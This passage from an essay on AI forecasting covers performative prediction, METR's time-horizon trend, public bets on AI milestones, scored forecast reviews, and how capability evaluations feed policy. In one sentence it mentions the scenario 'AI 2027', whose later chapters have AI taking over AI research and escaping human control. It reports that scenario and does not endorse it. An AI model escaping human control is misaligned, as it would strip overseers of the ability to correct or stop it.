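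Alexander worries that citing a control system could become "a fully general excuse" for any policy with no visible effect. One safeguard is to measure effort separately. If people are holding a trend steady, effort should rise when the work gets harder, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips.

A trend line may stay straight through several changes of method because the obstacles are small, or because companies are spending ever more to overcome them. In the second case, the line can stay straight until the companies run out of money or researchers, so forecasters should watch the spending as closely as the line.

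AI companies work harder when progress slows, but unlike a thermostat, they have little reason to ease off when it speeds up, since customers pay extra for the best model. METR's trend line has steepened, whereas a control system would have held it at the old slope. Moore's law is a closer parallel to the supply of computation than to AI progress, because chipmakers, power companies and data centre builders all have to plan years ahead for one another's needs.

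### A forecast that is half its own cause

A small model shows how a forecast can be both accurate and partly responsible for its own accuracy. Suppose a technology improves by 20 percent a year if nobody expects any improvement, and that every percentage point people forecast adds half a point because companies invest more:

g = 20 + 0.5f

Here f is the forecast and g is actual growth, both in percent a year. If everyone forecasts 40 percent, growth is 20 + 20 = 40 percent. The forecast comes true, and it causes half the growth. Over ten years the technology improves 29-fold, compared with about 6-fold without the forecast.

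Forecasters could reach 40 percent without knowing the formula. If they predict 20 percent, they see growth of 30 percent. They then predict 30 and see 35, then predict 35 and see 37.5, and so on towards 40.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues analysed this kind of process in the machine learning paper "Performative Prediction" (2020). In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may not repay and therefore charges more interest, which makes repayment less likely. They call a prediction performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces, as 40 percent is here. They proved that repeatedly updating a prediction leads to a stable one if the data change little enough in response to it.

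In the growth example, each extra point of forecast has to add less than one point of growth. If it added 1.2 points, a forecast of 20 percent would produce 44 percent growth, and using each result as the next forecast would produce 73 percent and then 107 percent. Speculative bubbles grow in this way until the money runs out.

The next table gives four versions of the model. In all of them, a forecast of 40 percent comes true.

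| Growth if people forecast none | Growth added by each point forecast | Growth if people forecast 40% | Growth if people forecast 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 40% | 30% |
| 4% | 0.9 | 40% | 22% |
| 60% | −0.5 | 40% | 50% |

In the last row, forecasts are counterperformative because higher forecasts reduce growth. If everyone has always forecast 40 percent, the record looks the same in every row. We therefore can't tell from a history of accurate forecasts how much of the progress the forecasts caused.

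To test whether forecasts bring about what they predict, researchers need a forecast that changed for reasons unrelated to the technology. METR provided a small example in March 2026, when it corrected a fitting mistake and cut its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. The models hadn't changed, so any resulting change in investment would have come from the revised estimates. That revision was probably too small to have a detectable effect on companies' budgets, but a larger one might be informative.

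### What belief can buy in AI

Belief affects AI progress largely through money. Belsunces Gonçalves describes how hype convinces investors that an opportunity is about to close, so they hurry to commit. Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, and many admitted that they often had to exaggerate their promises slightly to secure funding.

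Companies can buy more computation if they expect it to be useful. A scaling law is a curve that shows the loss a model reaches with a given amount of computation. A confident company may buy 100 times the computation instead of 10 times, and so reach a lower loss, but its confidence doesn't change the curve. If the curve had gone flat after the first tenfold increase, the company would have wasted the money it spent beyond that point, however confident it was.

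Moore's law describes what an industry achieved each year, which depends partly on how hard it tried, while an AI scaling law describes the result of an experiment that a sceptic could run too. *Of Silicon Valley, AI, and the Laws of Infinite Growth* misses this difference when it calls both "lore", or folk beliefs that the industry treats as laws of nature, although that is a fair description of how some executives talk. The essay is more convincing when it doubts that a lower loss guarantees any particular ability.

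Belief can improve the response curve indirectly, because confident investors pay for researchers who may find better training methods, but that research can fail. Galanos describes two periods, in the mid-1970s and early 1990s, when AI had not lived up to its promises and investors lost trust. More recently, OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat through nearly three years of intense enthusiasm for AI.

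Even for computation, the trend began before the famous charts. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing several-fold a year since the early 2010s, while OpenAI published its scaling law in 2020 and METR published its chart in 2025. This resembles the first decade of Moore's law, when the prediction came true without much help from people who believed it.

Forecasts probably matter more now because the sums are much larger. A laboratory could triple a $10,000 training run out of curiosity, but a company that wants to triple a $1 billion run has to convince investors that the result will be worth it. They will ask what the next model will be able to do, and the company can use a trend line to answer. Spending could therefore also fall quickly if investors stopped believing the trend, even if the response curve had not changed.

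### Training for what people measure

Benchmark scores fall between computation and loss in how much a forecast can influence them. A company can't raise a score just by believing the forecast, but it can train its models on tasks similar to those in the benchmark. Every company also learns from a well-known forecast which score its rivals and investors will be watching. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Becker writes that the intuition behind trend lines drives the goals and forecasts of the major AI companies, but this is an informed observer's impression rather than a measurement.

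Becker's explanations for why METR's trend has been steeper since 2024 show how hard it is to detect this effect. Many people credit reinforcement learning with speeding up AI progress in general. Becker is sceptical and suspects some combination of these:

- The tasks that tell METR most about the best models increasingly resemble the tasks companies train on.
- METR's harder tasks may suit AI models unusually well, for example because some let a model check its score as often as it likes.
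- The trend may have steepened by chance, since there are so few data points, though this becomes less plausible as more models arrive.

The first explanation, as Becker gives it, could hold even if companies aren't training for METR's chart. Testers want tasks that a computer can mark easily, and so do companies that use reinforcement learning, so both would choose similar tasks even if neither had heard of the other. The measured progress is real, but it covers a narrowing share of all the work people might want done, and Becker thinks a more representative set of tasks would show slower progress.

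Becker also roughly divides the progress between two stages of training. Training on huge amounts of text improves models at nearly everything, because nobody selects the text very narrowly. Later training improves them mainly at the kinds of problems a company pays to include. Becker suggests, very informally, that general abilities might double every six months, with extra progress wherever companies direct it.

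That is two doublings a year, compared with about 2.8 on METR's chart. On these figures, a little over a quarter of the measured doublings would come from companies choosing to concentrate on programming and AI research. If companies later moved that effort to law or accounting, METR's trend would slow and progress in those fields would speed up.

Whether a forecast causes any of the extra progress depends on why companies chose programming. They may have chosen it because programmers are expensive and code is easy to check, reasons that would hold without any forecast. They may also have chosen it because they expect AI to automate AI research soon, an expectation that rests partly on trend lines. Most companies probably have both reasons, so the size of the forecasts' effect is unknown.

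Researchers could at least test Becker's first explanation by comparing progress on tasks that are easy to mark with progress on similar tasks that need human judges. If both improve at the same rate, companies' choice of training tasks has little effect on the slope. The gap that Naam found between METR's chart and OpenAI's internal records suggests that the choice does matter, though the records cover only a few months.

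### Accurate forecasts and who answers for them

A forecast can be good even if it helps bring about what it predicts. Mäki notes that if using a theory makes the world more like the theory, the theory becomes more accurate. Someone deciding whether to train as a programmer needs to know how capable AI will be in five years, whether or not investors' optimism contributes to that progress. Critics who show that a trend is self-fulfilling have therefore not shown that it will stop.

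Whether forecasts help bring about what they predict affects who is responsible for the result. If they have no effect, an AI forecaster is no more responsible for the growth than a weather forecaster is for rain. If half the growth comes from people acting on the forecast, those people are partly responsible, though some much more than others. Moore made predictions and also ran a company that could carry them out. Altman promises predictable returns from more computation and raises the money to buy it. METR publishes a chart that others may act on but doesn't build data centres, so it has a much stronger case than Altman for saying that it is only describing the trend.

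Some forecasters hope their predictions turn out wrong. MacKenzie and Bamford give an example from finance, where people adopted models by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot to make the world those models described less likely. They call this deliberate counterperformativity. Someone who publishes a scenario of AI catastrophe may be attempting the same thing, and if the warning works, the prediction will look wrong afterwards. But a scenario in which the leading company gains enormous power can also persuade readers to join the AI race. The same document could lead one government to restrict AI and another to fund it, and it is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

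People have more control over a self-fulfilling trend than over one that would continue whatever they believed, though less than the term "self-fulfilling" suggests. In the model with a base rate of 20 percent, growth would continue at 20 percent even if everyone stopped expecting growth. A single sceptical company would have even less effect if its competitors carried on. Japanese companies took the customers of the American chipmakers who fell behind in the 64K generation, so the industry did not slow down.

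The chip roadmaps show that rival companies can coordinate on a fast pace. Each company gained by keeping up with the others, so the arrangement needed little enforcement. But an agreement to go slowly would give every company a reason to break it, so someone would need the power to check compliance and punish violations.

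## Bets and scored predictions

People can check a forecast once its date has passed, even if the forecast helped to cause what it predicted. Many extrapolators also bet on the result, or challenge their opponents to do so. A bet makes both sides say exactly what they mean, set a date, and lose something if they are wrong.

Agreeing on what a prediction means is difficult. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Someone who says only that AI will "match people by mid-century" can use either definition to claim success or excuse failure.

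The usual model is a 1980 wager between the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make raw materials scarce, and the economist Julian Simon, who expected people to find more of them or use substitutes. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth of each of five metals, and Simon bet that they would be cheaper in 1990 after adjusting for inflation. All five were, and Ehrlich posted him a cheque for $576. But economists later reran the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them, so Simon's win was rather weak evidence about scarcity in general.

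The odds in a bet also show how confident someone needs to be to expect a profit. A person who risks S dollars to win W dollars breaks even on average if their chance of winning is S/(S + W). The table applies this formula to six bets about AI.

| Who expects more from AI, and who expects less | Stakes | Deadline | Break-even chance for the first side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, Mitchell Kapor | $10,000 each | 2029 | 50% |
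| Scott Alexander, a reader called Vitor | $100 each | June 2025 | 50% |
| Matthew Barnett, Bryan Caplan | $500 each | January 2029 | 50% |
| Miles Brundage, Gary Marcus | $20,000 against $2,000 | End of 2027 | 91% |
| Holden Karnofsky, Bryan Caplan | $1,000 against $5,000 | End of 2044 | 17% |
| William MacAskill and two others, Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho | $60,000 against $240,000 | End of 2033 | 20% |

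### Tests, exams and Olympiads

In 2002, Kurzweil bet Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each spend two hours typing to the computer and two hours to each of three people. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank as high for humanness as at least two of the people.

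In 2025, researchers in San Diego reported that after five-minute conversations with GPT-4.5 and a real person, people picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. That passes many people's idea of a Turing test, but it doesn't settle the bet, which gives judges two hours to find a weakness.

Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bet against AI after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. He reasoned in *AI Bet!* that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise. Barnett, then at Epoch AI, bet that by January 2029 an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms.

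Three months later, GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, above the 60 needed for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that he had expected a C that year and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He wondered whether his published answers had leaked into the training data, so he tried an exam for a new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 got the highest score in the class.

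Caplan wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me" but did not concede, because he thought he still had a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. That estimate is about right if the AI has a 90 percent chance of an A on each exam, since it would then miss the target 11 percent of the time. Today's models are much better than GPT-4, so his chances are presumably lower.

Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, notes that Caplan had won all 24 of his previous bets. One of Caplan's readers had explained that such a record can mislead, because someone who always bets against new technologies will be right at least 95 percent of the time but will miss every important one until it is obvious.

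Barnett had bet the other way not long before. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, he and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of a list of AI milestones would happen by the start of 2026. Traders on Manifold's prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* later gave them an 8 percent chance of winning.

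Marcus and Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose much harder tasks. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten, and AI has to manage eight. Six of them call for the abilities of an ordinary adult or an expert, such as following the plot of a new film or writing a legal brief without inventing cases. So Brundage also needs at least two of the other four:

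- Pulitzer-calibre books
- Oscar-calibre screenplays
- Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check

Brundage needed to be 91 percent confident of winning for the bet to be worth taking at the odds he gave. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 percent chance.

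The two made the bet as concrete as they could, but had to leave the hardest parts to judges. In September 2026, OpenAI published its agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The judges may have to decide whether something like that is a "Nobel-calibre" discovery with little human involvement. Losing also costs less than the stakes suggest, because both men promised to donate their full amounts whatever happens, and the winner only gets to choose the charity.

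The mathematician Daniel Litt, whose concerns led to a narrower task about proofs, also made a bet in March 2025, wagering that AI would not be writing mathematics papers worthy of a prestigious journal by the agreed deadline. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded.

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano compared their probabilities, without staking money, that AI would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16 percent, and Christiano put it below 8 percent. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42.

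Since Yudkowsky had given this about twice Christiano's probability, it should double the odds that people give to his view over Christiano's. Someone who had thought Christiano three times as likely to be right should now say one and a half times. That is a small change, because both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. It also went against the one who trusts trend lines more. Christiano expects fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky expects sudden leaps. (Christiano gave under 4 percent to AI solving the hardest problem, and neither Google's model nor OpenAI's did.)

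### A victory declared three years early

Alexander's bet began in June 2022 with a complaint that the image generator DALL-E 2 mixed up details in its prompts. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems "to go away with a few months of future research". Vitor thought fixing them would require a real internal model of the world, and was willing to bet.

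They agreed on five scenes, including a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. A program would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win $100 if, by 1 June 2025, at least one picture was right "in every particular" for three of the five scenes. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* announced victory that September. Google's Imagen did not produce images of people, so Alexander had asked for robots instead. He thought it had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly, provided that a robot in a little hat counted as a farmer. Google had announced Imagen in May, so in his view AI could already do this before he made the bet.

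Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to judge the pictures. Nine of them accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the llama because the bell looked like a globe and wasn't clearly on the tail. Nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. When other workers had to guess the instructions from the pictures, none of them mentioned a cathedral or a bell on a tail. Alexander withdrew his claim.

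Metaculus forecasters also expected a quick win. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90 percent that a model would win in 2023, as judged by Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI. Chen tested DALL-E 3 in January 2024 and accepted only its images of the cat and the farmer. The forecasters had misjudged the software, Chen's standards, or both.

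Graders still disagreed a year later. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's newer model four out of five. Alexander gave the same model three when he looked at a claim about it from around that time. He waited until the deadline, when GPT-4o got all five scenes right at the first attempt. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* quotes Gwern agreeing. Gwern was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Even if that picture had failed, Alexander would have won four to one.

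Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast of "a few months" was badly wrong on the strict reading, which took at least two years to satisfy. On his own lenient reading, it took no time at all. In many AI forecasts, a slightly stricter definition of success can likewise move the date by years.

The result is also weak evidence about why AI improved. Surge AI had described the bet as a test of whether bigger models would be enough, without fundamentally different ones. Unlike DALL-E 2, GPT-4o draws pictures with the same model that handles language. The terms required only that some program draw the scenes, so Alexander could win whether the improvement came from size or design. GPT-4o still failed when Alexander asked it to combine a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven in one picture. He takes this as a difference of degree, though Vitor could reasonably disagree.

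### Betting on the economy

Some skeptics prefer to bet on the economy, where AI companies have less control over the measurements. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) has the largest stakes in the table. The philosopher MacAskill and two others win if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. Ho and the economist Moll win if it doesn't.

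Most of the document deals with ways someone could win for the wrong reason. If output fell 15 percent in a recession and fully recovered the next year, it would grow by 17.6 percent that year, so the parties measure growth from the previous peak. The bet uses the number of humans even if statisticians start counting AI systems as part of the population. If growth comes out between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the government's third estimate.

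People may learn little from even a carefully written bet at long odds. Suppose MacAskill thinks the chance of such growth is 25 percent and Moll thinks it is 2 percent (both figures are invented). If the growth comes, Moll's view looks very bad, because MacAskill gave it 12.5 times the probability. If it doesn't come, Moll gave that outcome only 1.3 times the probability that MacAskill did, so MacAskill could lose the bet and reasonably keep almost the same view.

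Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, has the same feature. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* explains that Karnofsky wins if world output in some year by 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Quadrupling in 20 years takes average growth of 7.2 percent a year. Caplan decides whether either outcome has plausibly happened, so Karnofsky is relying on his opponent's honesty.

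The writer Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a bet that the US economy would stay roughly normal until February 2029. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer as saying he used economic statistics because vague terms like AGI let people "move the goalposts endlessly". According to *zeshen's Shortform*, deBoer wins even if unemployment reaches 18 percent or the economy grows by 35 percent in three years.

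But deBoer wins only if every condition holds, and one is that no official occupational category loses half its jobs. zeshen would side with deBoer on every listed condition except that one, because some categories are tiny. With ten independent conditions, each 95 percent likely to hold, deBoer would win only about 60 percent of the time. Traders in the Manifold market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put his chances at 61 percent.

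This time the trend extrapolator, Alexander, declined the terms. In a reply quoted in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he says he expects AGI in the early 2030s and large economic effects a few years later, and he offers the same bet for 2036. The later date is consistent with his forecasts, but it means nobody can test this part of them for ten years.

### Scoring many forecasts at once

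The outcome of a single bet can depend on a detail such as a bell or an orange basketball, so researchers also score large numbers of forecasts. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran one of the first such contests for AI. In 2021 he paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by each June from 2022 to 2025. The 2022 MATH results surprised these forecasters, whose median forecast had been about 13 percent. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt admits that he also expected too little progress. But on another of the four benchmarks, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering, progress was slower than the forecasters expected.

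In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament about threats to humanity with experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting political events. The institute's 2025 review found that the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning an Olympiad gold by 2025, while experts had given 8.6 percent. The forecasters had also expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost less than OpenAI had probably already spent on GPT-4.

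The forecasters made the opposite mistake about some climate technologies, which progressed more slowly than they predicted. Those who did well on the short-range questions were about as worried about extinction as those who did badly, so forecasting AI benchmarks accurately gives little reason to trust someone's estimate of the risk to humanity.

Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with year-end scores. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the result was 20 points higher than the median forecast. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median forecast was 60 percent. Epoch AI first recorded a result of 66.3 and called the forecast fairly close, then corrected the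 result to 72.6.

#### Todd's review

The broadest recent review is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had erred most, AI experts had done better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

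| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
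| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | About 2054 (AI researchers, median) | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were more optimistic than most people's but still far too low. He had also given the mathematical breakthrough only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted something like it in July 2025, and Marcus had called the prediction "pure fantasy".

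Todd attributed his errors in part to uncertainty. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged low scores. A rise from 2 to 4 percent roughly doubles the odds of success on a question, from 1 to 49 to 1 to 24, even though it looks trivial. A rise from 10 to 20 percent slightly more than doubles them. Progress that seems to speed up sharply in the middle of a benchmark may therefore have been just as fast near the bottom.

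These results are not fully independent, because all the forecasts cover the same 18 months, in which AI progress sped up on many measures at once. Anyone who missed the acceleration would have been too low on nearly every line of the table, so the table is closer to one test of whether people foresaw it than to six separate tests.

The timing also favours Todd's conclusion, because he wrote in October 2026 about several forecasts for the end of December. A forecast that a score has already passed is certainly too low, but nobody can be sure a forecast was too high until the year is over. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out to be too high.

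Forecasters did well on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. So far, this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption. But *AI 2027* also puts its most dramatic changes later, so normal economic statistics in 2026 are consistent with both.

#### Two sets of dated predictions

According to Todd, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and had AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months later. Reaching that point would take about 26 months at 90 percent of the scenario's pace and about 33 months at 70 percent, which puts the date between mid-2027 and around the end of that year. Its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning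 about $65 billion.

The scenario has been more accurate than most forecasts, but mainly on how fast AI would improve and how much companies would earn. That record does not test the scenario's later chapters, in which AI takes over AI research and escapes human control.

Schrittwieser's September 2025 prediction that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 shows why bettors argue over terms. The prediction was right for METR's tasks at a 50 percent success rate, since METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours in February. If Todd's figures are correct, it was wrong at an 80 percent success rate, because the best models reached three hours in April and Todd expected only about six by December. On Naam's figures for real work inside OpenAI, it was wrong by a factor of about 40.

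Schrittwieser also predicted that a model would match human experts in many industries before the end of 2026. That happened early by OpenAI's own comparison, in which graders in December 2025 judged GPT-5.2's work at least as good as a professional's about 71 percent of the time. But the tasks came with clear instructions, so the result doesn't show whether a model could do those professionals' jobs.

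#### Checking whether probabilities mean anything

Cotra has tried to make her predictions easier to score. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reviews ten predictions in five areas, including video games and mathematics. For each area, she had named one task she gave AI an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one she gave a 20 percent chance. If her probabilities are accurate, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. If it manages nine of the ten, her probabilities were too low. Ten tasks are too few to prove much, but she can repeat the exercise every year.

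She delegated much of the scoring to two AI models. AI is now good at forecasting too. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that extrapolators had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled humans on its benchmark, meaning that the institute could not find a statistically significant difference between them.

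de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and now thinks they are close. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, which gives him an interest in the new opinion. But AI forecasters also held five of the top ten places in a public contest that August, and anyone can check that.

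### Predictions that came too soon

Todd found that people underestimated AI, but bold forecasts have also failed. AI Forecast Ledger grades what it calls the loudest public predictions, and four of the five it has settled were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Marcus offered Musk a bet that Musk would have lost, and an investor raised the offer to $10 million, according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*.

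Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, written after the deadline, put the figure at about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that companies used. Todd found that what company leaders promised in six months usually took six to 18. He judges them less harshly than the Ledger does because he measures how late an event was, while the Ledger counts the same delay as a miss. The Ledger's approach is more useful for deciding whether to hire programmers this year, and Todd's is more useful for planning the next decade.

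The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the industry, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Its hit rate of 48 percent can't be compared with Todd's results or the Ledger's, because hit rates depend on how hard the predictions are. A forecaster can score 95 percent by predicting only safe things, and 30 percent may be a very good result if all the predictions are surprises.

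People also lose bets on AI doing badly. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet at five to one between Remmelt, who bet on a crash by the end of 2026, and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), who bet against it. Remmelt wins only if at least two of three figures fall below set limits. The limit for Anthropic is $400 million in annual revenue, and in September the company was earning at about 160 times that rate. OpenAI is also far above its limit of $1.6 billion, so Remmelt has almost certainly lost.

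### Who bets, and when they find out

The people who take public bets don't represent either side well. A cautious doubter who thinks AI might pass an exam by 2029 won't offer even odds against it, so someone more certain, like Caplan, takes the bet. When that person loses, extrapolators can easily overestimate how wrong doubters in general were. Bold extrapolators can mislead in the same way, and Brundage's 91 percent is very weak evidence of what most people who expect fast progress believed.

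Bets with deadlines create another bias. If AI does the task, the bet can end early, but if it doesn't, the doubter has to wait for the deadline. MacAskill could win his growth bet in 2030, while Moll can't win before 2034. Suppose people made ten bets in 2025, all running to 2030, and those betting on AI eventually won half. They would have won every bet settled by 2027. A list of settled bets will therefore overstate extrapolators' success while many bets are still open. This bias doesn't reverse the losses skeptics have already taken, but it makes a success rate calculated from settled bets alone misleading.

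Even with those allowances, technical skeptics who said that particular tasks were out of reach have a bad record. Vitor, Caplan and Litt accepted clear terms, and AI did what they doubted or came close enough to change their minds. They deserve credit for accepting those terms. Litt also deserves credit for conceding, and Caplan for publishing, within three months, a result that embarrassed him. Skeptics have done better against the most extreme dates, and they have not yet lost on economic questions.

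### Refusing to bet

Critics of quantification mostly stay out of these contests, and their arguments suggest why. Betting on a benchmark means accepting that its score measures the ability in dispute, which Raji and colleagues deny for any benchmark that claims to be general. Many of the Yavapai refused to name a price for their land, and a critic can refuse to name a score for "understanding" on similar grounds. Other critics aren't arguing about the pace of progress. Gebru, for example, could lose a bet that a company's face-analysis software would stay inaccurate and still object to the police using it.

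Money is another reason. Ho staked $200,000, which few sociologists could match, and onlookers may assume that people who can't afford a bet lack conviction. Bets can also turn an argument into a personal contest. The economist Tyler Cowen complained of this after losing a bet on unemployment to Caplan. One reader of a post by Caplan (2016) replied that the complaint would have been more convincing if Cowen had made it before he lost.

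Extrapolators reply that people who never say what would prove them wrong learn nothing, because they can keep the same opinion whatever AI does. Alex Tabarrok, the economist who hears appeals in Caplan's exam bet, once called a bet "a tax on bullshit". Caplan had stated the terms of his bet, so he had to explain himself in public.

This reply is right about critics who also predict that progress will stall, or who call a new result hype. Those are claims about what AI can do, so someone can specify how to test them. Gebru and Bender, for instance, could have said in advance which mathematical result would count as novel. Unless critics do this, readers can't tell whether they object to the scores on principle or would rather not have their forecasts checked.

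People can risk being wrong without betting, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they tested products that might have passed. Critics could also propose bets that test their own theory, such as how far a model's score will fall on newly written questions, or whether the gap between METR's tasks and companies' internal records will widen next year. Extrapolators would then have to take the other side or admit that they expect the same thing.

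## What capability numbers may decide in policy

A government that distrusts a trend line can't decline to bet on it, as an individual can, because leaving AI companies alone is also a policy. Extrapolators therefore want officials to act on trend lines before anyone can be certain they will hold.

Their main reason is that governments are slow. Suppose METR's curve is roughly right and time horizons double every 131 days, while a law takes 18 months to draft, pass and bring into force. If legislators start when models can do 12-hour tasks, the law will take effect when models can do tasks of about 217 hours, which is more than a working month. Even if the true doubling time is 200 days, models will by then be able to do tasks that take two working weeks. Laws can take much longer than 18 months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its duties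 for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. Sarma and colleagues suggest preparing for AI as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing how likely it is. Governments would decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their approach, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or doing more than half of AI research. By Faisal's figures, the best models could already do about a week's work in November 2026, so the first of these events could be only one or two doublings in task length away.

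### Who supplies the warning

Critics of quantification can accept all this and still object that the companies under discussion, or people close to them, produce most of the numbers. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026), an essay in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, argues that policymakers increasingly treat AI evaluations as if they were technical standards. In the usual American definition, a standard is an agreed way of doing something technical that experts develop and a recognised body approves, whereas a company can write an evaluation by itself in a few weeks.

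Abdu and Jacobs think this moves authority from regulation to evaluations, and from experts in privacy, civil rights or consumer protection to experts in AI. OpenAI, for instance, evaluates its models for risks to children and for election misinformation. A score in either area depends on someone's view of what counts as harm, a question people would normally debate in public.

The same thing happens with catastrophic risks. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR had earlier found that every policy it studied relied on capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose "intolerable levels of risk" without enough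 safeguards. Developers can measure whether a model helps novices follow a laboratory procedure, but how much extra danger the public should tolerate is not a technical question.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show how hard it can be for outsiders to check a warning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable motive, and METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. But the assessment helped set off a wave of alarm in Washington and elsewhere, as *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes, and legislators could not see most of the evidence behind it.

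A test can be useful even if a private group created it. Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested American electrical goods since the 1890s, began with money from insurers. Insurers had to pay when a faulty product burned a building down, so they had reason to want strict tests. An AI company that tests its own model has more mixed motives, since a bad result may delay a product.

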